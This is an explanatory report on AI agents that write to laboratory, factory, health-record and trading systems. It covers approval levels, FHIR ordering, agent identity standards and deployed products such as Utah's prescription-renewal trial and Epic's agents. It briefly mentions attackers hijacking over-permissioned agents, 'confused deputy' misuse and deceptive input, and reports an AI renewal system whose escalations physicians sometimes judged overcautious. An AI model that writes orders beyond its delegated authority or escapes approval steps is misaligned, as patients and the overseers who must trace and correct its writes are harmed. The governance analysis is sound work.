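# AI agents that write to laboratory, manufacturing, health-record and trading systems

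## What are these systems, and what is an agent's write?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools, which are functions that search a database, fill in a form or send a command. Some agents can now change entries in the software that hospitals, laboratories, factories and brokers use for their daily work. Much of that software serves as a system of record, meaning that the organisation treats its entries as the official facts and acts on them. If a patient's chart shows one dose and a nurse remembers another, staff normally follow the chart. A write is any action that creates, changes or deletes an entry in such a system, or that sends an order or command through it.

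### Four systems of record

A laboratory information management system (LIMS) tracks samples and the tests that a laboratory runs on them. The research firm Gartner says it covers the process "from sample login to the reporting of results". LIMSWiki's *LIMS feature* lists assigning, scheduling and tracking the work as the steps in between. Many of these systems also exchange data directly with instruments. *Laboratory Information Management Systems (LIMS)*, by the software vendor CapMinds, describes a LIMS that sends test instructions to an instrument, imports the readings and matches them to the right sample by barcode. The typical write is the release of a test result. Until someone releases it, a reading is the laboratory's internal working data. Afterwards, a physician may use it to choose a treatment, or a drug maker's quality staff may use it to decide whether a batch can leave the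 plant.

Factories keep production data in a manufacturing execution system (MES), which directs the work and records which materials went into which lot, on what equipment, and how far each order has got. In 1997 the trade association MESA International defined the scope of an MES as "from order launch to finished goods", and Automation World's *MES Definition Work Continues* still found that definition practical. ISA-95, an industry standard, sorts factory software into levels. Siemens' *ISA-95 framework and layers* places the MES at level 3, between the business planning software at level 4 and the control systems and devices at levels 2 and 1, so entries travel both up and down. According to the US standards institute NIST (1999), the functions of an MES include dispatching jobs, batches, lots and work orders to the shop floor in the order the work has to happen. A typical write is the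 disposition of a batch, which marks it as released, held for rework or rejected. The next production step, or the warehouse, acts on that status without testing the batch again.

An electronic health record (EHR) holds a patient's chart and carries orders for drugs, tests and referrals. The typical write is a drug order, which several people act on in turn. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from a US patient-safety programme, describes the sequence. With paper prescriptions, a pharmacist or technician first had to read and understand the order. An electronic order goes directly to the recipient without that step. The pharmacist checks for interactions and allergies and releases the drug, and in a hospital a nurse usually gives it. A 2013 meta-analysis that PSNet cites found prescribing errors 48% less likely with electronic ordering than with paper, but usability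 tests have shown that systems with built-in safety warnings still accept and process unsafe orders.

In trading, an investment firm's order management system lists the orders its staff intend to send, have sent and have completed, while a broker's system holds customers' accounts and the connection to the exchange. The legal line between the two is not always clear. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges that Neovest, an order entry and management system, had acted as an unregistered broker. National Law Review's *Order Management System’s SEC Settlement Leaves More Questions Than Answers* argues that the settlement left the industry without meaningful guidance.

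In a trading system, the typical write is an order, such as one to buy 200 shares at no more than a stated price. A machine usually receives it first, and the exchange's computers match it with someone else's opposite order, often in a fraction of a second. According to *Market Access*, by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, individuals, hedge funds, banks and insurers can reach an exchange through a broker's access. The broker must check each order before it gets there. The SEC's rule requires these checks to reject any order outside appropriate limits of price or size, but an order of ordinary size for the wrong company's shares would pass.

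### Agents, reading and writing

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says so in its guide for organisations that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and instead lists some common features. Agents plan with some independence and take several steps towards a goal that a user has set. IMDA describes an agent as built around a language model, with instructions that define its role, tools and sometimes a memory. The tools matter most here because a language model alone can only produce text, and tools let it write to databases, control devices or carry out transactions.

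*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents on a simulated health record, uses pneumonia to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A physician can ask a chatbot for the usual hospital treatment and get a paragraph in reply. An agent with the same task could calculate the patient's risk scores, check the chart for allergies and earlier cultures, and queue antibiotic orders.

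In one task from the test, the user asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a given threshold, to order a replacement dose of 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 of shortfall. If the threshold is 3.5 and the reading is 3.2, the right order is for 30 milliequivalents. The agent has to find the reading, compare it with the threshold, calculate the dose and submit the order, so the order depends on what it finds in the record. At each step, it can send a GET request to read an entry, send a POST request to create one, or finish. Jiang and colleagues gave it nine functions in FHIR, the standard format and interface for health-record data. Six of them only search, and the other three create entries: a vital sign, a medication request and a procedure order.

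(The orders in this test went nowhere. Jiang and colleagues checked their content against rules written for each kind of task, and simply told the agent that its request had succeeded.)

*Interoperability for the Agentic Lab Connecting Agents to LIMS and Beyond*, from the LIMS software vendor LabVantage, makes the same distinction for laboratories. Its examples of tools for agents include "retrieve chromatogram", which fetches an instrument's trace of the separated components of a sample, and "register sample", which creates an entry. In this design, the LIMS stays the official reference, and the agent works as another user under the laboratory's permissions. The document describes the design clearly enough, but it comes from a vendor selling the product and names no laboratory that routinely runs agents this way.

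Reading has hazards of its own, above all the exposure of private data. But a read leaves the record as it was.

### Three degrees of write authority

An organisation that lets an agent write has to decide where a person comes in.

With a draft for sign-off, the agent prepares an entry that has no effect until a person signs it. In the pneumonia example, Jiang and colleagues have the agent queue the antibiotic orders for the physician "to review and sign", and the pharmacy has no order to fill until the physician signs.

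Under per-write approval, the agent carries out the write itself, but only after a person has approved that particular write. Suppose an agent in a factory finds that a batch's test results are complete and within limits. It shows the quality manager the proposed change of status, the manager approves it, and the agent calls the function that marks the batch as released. If all goes well, the outcome is the same as with a draft. But the agent still has to make the write after the person approves it, and it may do so wrongly or not at all.

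A standing permission lets an agent's writes take effect without individual approval, within limits someone set beforehand. For example, an account holder might let an agent buy and sell shares up to a daily limit, and would see the trades only afterwards.

IMDA uses a finer scale, with four levels of human involvement. At the lowest level of autonomy a person directs and approves every step. At the next, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before it writes to a database or makes a payment. Then comes an agent that needs approval only at critical steps or failures, for example a payment above a set amount, and finally one that works without approval, subject perhaps to an audit later. These levels describe an agent's whole way of working, whereas the three degrees describe a single write, so the two scales do not line up exactly. An agent on IMDA's third level has a standing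 permission for small payments and needs per-write approval for large ones. (The levels come from version 1.0 of the framework, of January 2026; IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June.)

An organisation can give an agent different degrees of freedom for different tasks. A hospital could let an agent record blood pressures under a standing permission but only draft drug orders. Because approvals take people's time, organisations tend to move towards looser permissions. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions in particular.

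### How agents differ from older automation

Software wrote to these systems long before language models could. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the proposal for its rule on pre-trade controls, already pointed to the increased speed and automation of trading. A rule-based trading program might sell a holding whenever its price drops 2% below the day's opening, without anyone entering the order. Some laboratories release routine results automatically under fixed rules. In factories, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run machinery through control loops. In a control loop, as defined in NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), sensors measure the process, the controller compares the signal with a set point and adjusts a valve or motor, and the sensors measure again.

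All these programs follow steps that somebody fixed in advance. A programmer could handle the potassium task in the same way, with one query, one comparison and one multiplication. A tester could then try levels of 3.5 and 3.4, a missing value and a value in the wrong unit. The same input will give the same output next month, unless somebody changes the program. Where software controls physical equipment, such changes require regression testing, which checks that everything that worked before still works. NIST describes this testing as comprehensive, expensive and slow.

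An agent gets the potassium task as a sentence in English. It chooses each step at run time from the text it has read so far: the instruction, the hospital's notes on codes and dosing, and the results of its last search. A differently worded request can change what it does, and so can a remark in the chart that has nothing to do with potassium. IMDA says that agents' actions "emerge dynamically and adaptively from interactions instead of fixed logic", and concludes that an organisation will find it hard to test every possible outcome before deployment. It recommends a gradual roll-out with monitoring. A hundred successful trials can come close to checking the whole of a fixed program if they are chosen to cover its branches, but they only sample an agent's behaviour. How much they show about an agent depends on how closely they resemble the cases to come.

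Conventional software has some of the same risks. A fixed program with a wrong rule repeats its mistake at machine speed, and large programs have more branches than anybody tests. An agent's freedom can also be limited. IMDA advises organisations to hold agents to a written procedure and give them only the tools the task needs. The checks in the receiving system can stay fixed too. A broker's limit on order size applies wherever the order comes from, so an engineer can test it in the usual way even if an agent sends the orders. However, such a check catches only what its rule describes. The flexibility that makes it impossible to test an agent fully is also why people want one, since nobody has to foresee every phrasing of every request.

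### Why a wrong write matters more than a wrong answer

When a chatbot gets a potassium dose wrong, the person who asked knows where the figure came from and can question it before entering an order. When an agent writes the order itself, that person loses the chance to check the dose first. The pharmacist who receives the order sees a patient, a drug and a dose, much as with any other order, but not the search that found the wrong reading or the calculation that went wrong. Similarly, a warehouse worker sees a batch marked "released", and an exchange's computers receive only a share, a quantity and a price. The audit trail, a time-stamped log of who changed what, may well show that an agent made the entry, but the pharmacist has no particular reason to open it when filling the order.

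Downstream machines are even less likely to check the data they receive. In an example from IMDA, one agent in a supply chain invents an inventory figure, and other agents then order too much or too little stock, though each of them may do its own part correctly. The same can happen across the four systems, since an agent in the health record works out a dose from a test result released from the hospital's LIMS.

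People make bad entries too, and a doctor's mistake looks no different from an agent's on the pharmacist's screen. In one study that PSNet describes, prescribing errors fell after a hospital introduced electronic ordering, but problems with the new system itself accounted for almost half of those that remained. Agents may likewise make fewer errors than the people whose typing they replace, but different ones. Pharmacists and nurses have learned to look for the mistakes that doctors make, and those habits may not catch an agent's. This matters under a standing permission because pharmacists and nurses are then the first people to check the order.

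## How does an agent's write reach the record?

An agent's order passes through software that can reject it before a pharmacist sees it. How the agent connects to the system of record largely determines which checks the software runs and whose name appears on the order.

### Four routes

The system's vendor can build an agent into its own product. Such an agent can use functions that the vendor opens to nobody else, and the hospital or factory does not have to set up a connection. But it then depends on the vendor for what the agent can do and what the system logs about the agent.

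An agent that runs outside the system can use its application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. The FHIR standard defines one for health records. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) used it to test agents on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between physicians. The agents had 14 tools. Some sent GET requests to read laboratory results, notes or existing orders, and others sent POST requests to create medication orders, referrals, appointments or messages to patients. A task took 27 tool calls on average. Unlike in MedAgentBench, the server stored the orders, and a grading program looked them up afterwards.

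Developers who use APIs directly have to write code for each system they connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, spares them much of this work. An MCP server, often run by the system's vendor, is a program that presents the system's functions as a list of tools. The agent's software fetches the list, with each tool's name, purpose and parameters, and adds it to the text that the model reads. The model picks a tool and fills in the parameters. The agent's software then sends the call, and the MCP server turns it into a request that the system accepts. Tulip, a factory software vendor with an MCP server, gives three examples of tools: reading a table, fetching a machine's status and triggering a workflow.

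An agent can also use the system's screens as a person would, by reading, clicking and typing. This works even if the system has no API, although a moved button or an unexpected pop-up can cause the agent to make mistakes.

At HLTH, a health-care conference held in Las Vegas in November 2026, Brendan Keeler of the firm HTD Health argued that "MCP is just an API" and can reach only what the health record makes accessible (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). If the record's API has no function for stopping a drug, an MCP server built on it can't offer one. Keeler added that software that operates the record's screens can sometimes reach more of a workflow, so developers have a reason to use it when the API lacks a function. Seth Howard, an executive at the EHR vendor Epic, which plans MCP connections for 2027, said that direct connections can be faster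 and cheaper to run than software that navigates screens on a virtual machine. He accepted that screen automation is useful in some circumstances, but thought a direct connection was generally better where one exists.

They can both be right, since Keeler's point was about reach and Howard's mainly about cost. But greater reach also makes writes riskier. An agent cannot delete an order through an API that has no function for it, while an agent using the screens can press any button its login offers. However, the screens may show warnings about allergies or interactions, which an API request can bypass unless the server runs the same checks.

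### One potassium order, step by step

Suppose a physician asks an agent with a FHIR connection to apply MedAgentBench's potassium rule to a hypothetical patient, number 4471, again with a threshold of 3.5.

The agent first sends a GET request for the patient's potassium results, sorted from newest to oldest. The server returns an entry with the value, 3.2, its unit, the time of the sample, the patient's number and a status showing whether the result is final. The agent needs all of this because, for example, a reading from last week may not justify an order today.

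The reply goes into the text the model reads, and the model calculates a shortfall of 0.3 and a dose of 30 milliequivalents (mEq). In Liu and colleagues' set-up, as in most agents, the model then outputs the name of a tool and the values to fill in. A conventional program around the model sends the request and adds the server's answer to the history. If the hospital wants a person to approve each write, this program can hold the request until someone does.

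The order itself is a POST request containing a MedicationRequest, FHIR's format for a medication order. Its main fields give the drug (potassium chloride), the patient (4471), the dosage (30 mEq by mouth, once), the requester (the physician) and the time. Two further fields, intent and status, determine whether the pharmacy can act on the order. It can if the intent is "order" and the status is "active". If the status is "draft", the order is not yet ready to act on. One word in the request can therefore be the only difference between a draft for sign-off and a standing permission, so a hospital that wants only drafts should have the server refuse anything else from the agent.

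When the request arrives, the server checks permission. The request carries an access token, a string of characters that shows what its holder may do. Tokens of this kind usually follow OAuth, a standard for granting access. MCP uses it too, as its main method of authorising agents, according to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST. The server refuses the request if the token has expired or does not cover medication orders. (The earlier GET request had to pass the same kind of check.)

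The server then validates the order against FHIR's definitions, any profile (a stricter local version of the format) and its own business rules, such as a maximum dose. Aidbox, a FHIR server product, returns error 422 for an entry that breaks a profile or a rule. The FHIR specification, which the standards body HL7 maintains, also includes a validation endpoint, so an agent's program can test an order without creating it.

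If the order passes, the server commits it, which means storing it in the record. Google Cloud's FHIR service then returns the stored entry with an ID and a version ID that the server assigned. The agent's program can use the ID to read the order back and confirm that it exists. The server also adds an audit entry with the time, account and action.

Each step can stop some errors and not others:

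| Step | Can stop | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| GET for the laboratory value | A patient number that does not exist, since no result comes back | An old reading, or another patient's |
| The model's decision | An implausible reading, if the model picks it up | The model's own mistakes in calculation or choice of drug |
| Permission check | An agent with no right to order drugs | Any order within the agent's rights |
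| Validation | An order with no patient or an unknown status; a dose above the hospital's limit | A well-formed order for the wrong patient |
| Commit | A repeat of an earlier request, if it carries a request key | A repeat without a key |
| Audit entry | Nothing | Everything, though it helps people to trace errors later |

Suppose the agent swaps two digits and places the order for patient 4417. That patient exists, the physician has access to both charts, and 30 mEq is within the hospital's limit. Nothing in the request shows which patient the physician meant, so the server accepts it. If patient 4417 already has too much potassium, the extra dose could disturb the heart's rhythm. A rule that rejects potassium orders unless the patient's latest reading is low would probably stop this one. But somebody has to think of such a rule for each drug, and the potassium rule would not help if both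 patients had low readings.

### Why a retry can create a second order

Suppose instead that the server stores the correct order for patient 4471, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agent's program eventually reports a timeout, as it would if the request had never reached the server. If the program sends the POST again, the server receives another valid order and stores it under a new ID, and the patient may get 60 mEq instead of 30. Repeating a GET would not create a duplicate order, because a GET only reads data.

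A unique request key keeps retries from creating duplicate orders. The agent's program generates an identifier for the order before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. FHIR supports this through a conditional create, a request that includes a search, here for an order with that identifier. According to Oracle's *Conditional Create*, the server runs the search first and creates the entry only if it finds no match. If there is one match, Aidbox, a FHIR server, returns the existing entry, which shows that the first attempt worked. If there are several, it returns an error.

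Every retry of an order has to carry the same key. If the model responds to the timeout by writing the order again with a new key, the server will store both orders. Leaving keys and retries to the conventional program around the model is therefore safer. The search also has to be narrow, because a search for any potassium order for patient 4471 would stop the duplicate but also block a legitimate dose the next day.

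Some servers lack this function. An HL7 working group voted 12 to 0 to state in the FHIR specification that conditional operations are complex and that not every server should be expected to support them. In FHIR Chat's *Duplicate Patients* (2019), a developer asked how to avoid duplicate patient records, and Lloyd McKenzie answered that preventing duplicates is a business rule and that each server has to decide what counts as a duplicate. If the server lacks the function, the agent's program can search for the order before it tries again. An agent that works through the screens has to do much the same by checking the list of orders.

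### Whose name the write carries

The audit trail may record the order for patient 4417 under the physician's name, a general account or the agent's own name, depending on how the hospital gave the agent access.

The easiest way is for a physician to give the agent their login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, describes this as already common with both personal and company accounts. The agent can then do everything the physician can, even if the task doesn't require it. If the agent orders potassium, the audit trail shows that the physician ordered it, and nobody can tell from the trail which orders were the agent's. NIST considers this a particular problem for health information and financial transactions, which depend on non-repudiation, meaning proof of who did what that prevents people from later denying their actions. The same problem arises when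 an agent runs on someone's computer under their local account.

A shared service account belongs to software rather than a person. Several agents may use it on behalf of many users, so it needs enough rights for all their tasks. An agent working for a ward clerk may be able to order drugs even though the clerk cannot. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone gets it to use rights that they lack. The audit trail shows the same account name for every order, whichever agent placed it and whoever requested it. Many such accounts rely on a static API key, which works like a password that never changes. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, since anyone who finds it in a configuration file or a log can use it.

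NIST recommends a third arrangement, in which each agent has its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and is linked to the user or system that operates it. The physician delegates part of their authority, and the agent's token covers only that part. The audit trail can show that the agent placed the order on the physician's behalf, and an administrator can withdraw the agent's access without locking the physician out. Tulip describes a similar limit on an agent's authority in factories, where an agent can act only within the role of the user who invoked it.

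An agent with its own identity can still submit an incorrect order. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, covers guidance that recommends a distinct identity for every agent. The same guidance describes agents with excessive permissions that attackers have taken over, which could approve payments or change contracts and still look legitimate in the audit log.

### What a log needs

Suppose a nurse notices the potassium order for patient 4417 a week later. The server's audit trail gives the account, the time and the entry, which is enough to find the order but not to explain it. An investigator would need to know:

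- which user made the request, and in what words;
- which agent acted on it, with the instructions and tools it had at the time;
- which version of the model it used, since the provider may have replaced it since then;
- which entries the agent read, with their version IDs, because the laboratory may have corrected a result in the meantime;
- who approved the order, if anyone did, and what the approver saw on the screen.

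The entries that the agent read are often the most useful information for tracing an error. If the agent read patient 4471's potassium result and then placed an order for patient 4417, it mixed up the numbers when it wrote the order. If it read 4417's chart from the start, the error came earlier, possibly because the physician typed the wrong number.

A FHIR server cannot supply all of this, because it receives only the agent's requests. The agent's software has most of the rest. Liu and colleagues had their program record every model response, tool call and server reply, which suggests that capturing the data is not the hard part. A hospital also has to secure the log, which is full of patient data, and link it to the right entry in the record, possibly by using the request key. Even a complete log may not allow an exact replay, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

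Logs are also only useful if nobody can quietly change them. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions and intentions in a way that is tamper-proof and open to verification, and how to tie an agent's action to the human authorisation behind it. They put both to the public as open questions. (The legal duties on audit trails are a separate matter, for the sections on rules.)

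### Where the standards stand

Much of the technology for giving an agent its own identity already exists, because it was developed for other software. OAuth lets a user delegate access without handing over a password. The SPIFFE framework issues cryptographic identities to programs. Another specification, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to its rightful holder, so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it on its own. NIST says that organisations can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions for a particular service.

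It is harder to specify exactly what an agent may do with its access. A conventional token might permit medication orders in general. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows much finer permissions, such as a single potassium order of up to 40 mEq for patient 4471. If the hospital's software took the patient number from the chart the physician had open, and not from the agent, the server would refuse the order if the agent mistakenly entered patient 4417. This is one of the few ways to stop that error automatically, but it only works if the record system can enforce such detailed permissions.

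Delegation becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. The second agent should have no more authority than its part of the task requires, and the record should still show which person began the chain. According to NIST, ways to do this are still being explored in a specification called Transaction Tokens. NIST sees agents that consumers bring themselves as a greater challenge, because a company has little control over the agents' identities and may not be able to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would link an agent to its user.

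NIST has a project on the whole problem at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. It began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which was open for comment from February to April 2026. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a login standard, responded that the identity and access infrastructure beneath agents is "still maturing". Industry has also produced guidance, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers, and the guidelines apply to agents' tokens as well as people's.

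*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented ten design principles from the project in October. The principles drew on more than 600 responses to the concept paper, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also call for human involvement when the stakes rise and for an audit trail that the agent cannot alter. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, so that a model's mistake or deceptive input cannot widen those permissions.

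These principles are not yet a standard that a hospital could require when buying software. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. NIST plans demonstrations with commercial products and then a practice guide, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) The concept paper's possible use cases are office work, cybersecurity and software development, so organisations that want to let agents write to health records, laboratory systems, production lines or brokerage accounts will have to adapt the general advice themselves.

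## What do agents write in health records today?

Most agents sold for health records prepare entries that a clinician then signs. Utah has authorised a trial of an AI system that is meant to eventually send prescription renewals to pharmacies on its own.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the telehealth company Doctronic, for 12 months, to renew prescriptions with its AI system. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The office can temporarily set aside state rules for one company to test a technology. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

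The agreement lists 192 drugs, most of them for long-term conditions, such as amlodipine for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes and sertraline for depression. It excludes controlled substances. Doctronic also left out injectables for safety, co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list still includes drugs that need care, such as apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level. According to the Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, have since come off the list.

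To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the label and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries US prescription data. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal.

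Otherwise it has to pass the case to a physician. The agreement requires this when a case is more complex than a set threshold, when information conflicts (for example, if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose), or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one of Doctronic's physicians. These pharmacists have more reason to check closely than the one in the potassium example, because the agreement requires AI renewals to be labeled as such, though each renewal still names a licensed physician as the prescriber.

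The agreement loosens human review in phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, which amounts to per-write approval. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% a month. The last two phases would give the system a standing permission. The office later made the first step harder. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which is much less than the agreement requires.)

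In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, or about six or seven of every 100 requests, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the renewal. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overcautious.

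A second physician then looked at the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that 97% of renewals were judged appropriate by either the first or the second physician. This measure is lenient because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one of the two disagreed. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a medicine and the system never asked, the physician could agree with a renewal that was wrong. The office has started an independent review.

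The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. It reports no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The safety record is reassuring about the system with a physician behind it, but it isn't evidence of what would have happened if the renewals had gone straight to the pharmacy.

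That difference is central to the dispute over the trial. In April the state's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the agreement only after the launch, called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, a safeguard that the second phase would remove. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool substantially after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient.

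It is also unclear how well the renewals reach the patient's usual chart. The agreement exempts Doctronic's system from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients. The State of Utah's slides for the board include better health-record and continuity-of-care requirements among the changes to the trial. Without such requirements, a family doctor might not know that a patient had renewed a drug elsewhere.

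In January, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) described the programme as letting AI renew prescriptions "without physician involvement". That was the plan, but in August 2026 the trial was still in its first phase. Its 12-month term ended in October. The office says it decides whether the trial continues, and has not announced a decision in its FAQ. No published evidence shows that Doctronic's system has ever sent a renewal to a pharmacy without a physician's approval.

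Utah has also authorised trials in which Legion Health and August AI may renew existing prescriptions. In another, Nolla Health's system may start a treatment, by diagnosing mild acne and prescribing creams for it. At first, two physicians have to approve every Nolla prescription. The company can apply for looser review only if the physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the system has never missed a condition that should have stopped it.

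### Epic's agents inside the record

Epic, the market leader in health-record software, builds its agents into its own product. Art is for clinicians, Penny is for billing and operations staff, and Emmie is for patients.

Epic's Art follows the conversation during a visit, drafts the clinician's note and prepares orders. Epic released this function, AI Charting, in February 2026, when at least seven organisations were using it, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, said that it helped with "documentation, placing orders and writing notes". A month later, TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* reported that the tool "queues up orders". Placing orders implies more authority than queuing them, but most descriptions of Art suggest that it drafts orders for a clinician to sign off.

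Clinicians also use Art to write to patients. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, says that Art drafts a plain-language note about a test result, which the clinician can edit before it goes out. In August Epic introduced Ergo Visit, which combines Art and Emmie to suggest topics for an appointment and show which treatments similar patients received. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reports that it was live at one health system, Ochsner, and with five other physicians. These functions mainly read the record and advise the clinician.

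Epic's Penny helps prepare billing codes, requests for insurers to approve treatments in advance, and appeals against refused payments. According to Epic figures reported by HIT Consultant (2026), Summit Health submitted approval requests in 42% less time, and some of the most active users had over 20% fewer refusals related to coding. Neither figure measures whether the codes were correct, since an insurer may pay a claim with a wrong code. Epic wants future versions of Penny to complete coding and submit appeals independently. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, autonomous coding is to start with emergency and radiology visits. Epic presented this as a plan, and carrying it out would give Penny a standing permission.

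Epic's Emmie helps patients book appointments and deal with bills in the MyChart patient portal. Epic added a conversational version, Ask Emmie, in March 2026. It answers health questions using the patient's chart, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). Booking an appointment is a write, but the patient requests it and a clinician rarely needs to approve it. For 2026, Epic also planned to have Emmie help patients review their medication before a visit. If the patient's answers changed the medication list directly, mistakes could matter more than booking errors, because pharmacists check that list for interactions.

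Hospitals can also build their own agents with Agent Factory, which Epic announced in March 2026. By July two health systems had described what their agents did, in HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). At Advocate Health, one agent summarises a patient's history for the pharmacist who verifies a drug order. Others automate parts of infusion scheduling and send messages to patients through MyChart. ECU Health uses two agents to write summaries. ECU Health says one of them saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations, but HLTH does not explain how anyone checked. Most of these agents only produce text for staff to read, although HLTH calls them all autonomous.

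### An imaging report that leads to an appointment

In March 2026 Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, described a tool for handling incidental findings, which are things a radiologist notices while looking for something else. For example, a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia may show a small lung nodule, and the report may recommend a follow-up scan that a busy physician can easily overlook. Gerhart told TechTarget that the AI reads the report and can "not only put that into the patient's record, but also schedule an appointment".

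The tool therefore makes two writes, and the public descriptions don't establish whether a person approves either of them. Gerhart did not mention an approval step. *Health systems navigate Epic's growing AI portfolio*, in Becker's Hospital Review, listed "actionable follow-ups for radiology" among the functions available in 2025. This is probably the same tool or an earlier version, and the name may mean that it shows staff a follow-up to act on, but that is thin evidence of an approval step. The tool may not even be an agent. It could be a fixed program that uses a language model only to read the report.

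The answer matters because a wrong finding is harder to correct than an unnecessary appointment. If the tool misreads "no follow-up needed", a nurse or the patient may question the appointment, but the wrong finding could stay in the chart and influence later physicians. A hospital that uses the tool could find the answer by checking who is listed as the finding's author in the audit trail and what the appointment's status is before any staff member opens it.

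Epic credits Art with detecting 69% of lung cancers early at The Christ Hospital in Cincinnati, compared with a national average of 46%. The comparison cannot show how much the tool contributed, because the hospital's patients or screening may differ from the average. Still, it suggests why a hospital might accept some unnecessary appointments, since a patient whose nodule is overlooked can lose the chance of early treatment.

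### Connections between Epic and other software

The Epic agents described so far mostly write within Epic's software. In October 2026 Epic launched Connectors, which lets Art, Penny, Emmie and agents from Agent Factory look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Deans reports that developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's Showroom catalogue from March 2027. When an agent starts in Epic and writes elsewhere, its actions may be recorded across two audit trails.

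Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software through MCP. At the HLTH conference in November, Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, said that the company would build these incoming connections at the same time as the outgoing ones it had already planned for 2027. She gave no release month and did not specify which functions outside agents could call, so it is unclear whether they will be able to write to records. Her colleague Seth Howard said that patients and health systems, not Epic, decide which applications connect to their information.

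Epic is also exploring AI agents for routine visits, partly to reduce delays in getting appointments (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). An agent that handled a visit would presumably have to document it and perhaps order tests, but there is no product yet, so its permissions can't be examined.

### Oracle Health

Oracle Health sells a competing health record with its own Clinical AI Agent. Oracle added automated order creation to the agent earlier in 2026, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*. TechTarget does not say whether the agent creates draft orders or active ones.

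It is clearer who approves billing codes. In August Oracle announced that the agent would analyse the conversation during an outpatient visit and suggest codes for the clinician's fee. These codes are drafts that the clinician can review and confirm before submitting. Notes that clinicians dictate are also drafts, which they still have to check and sign.

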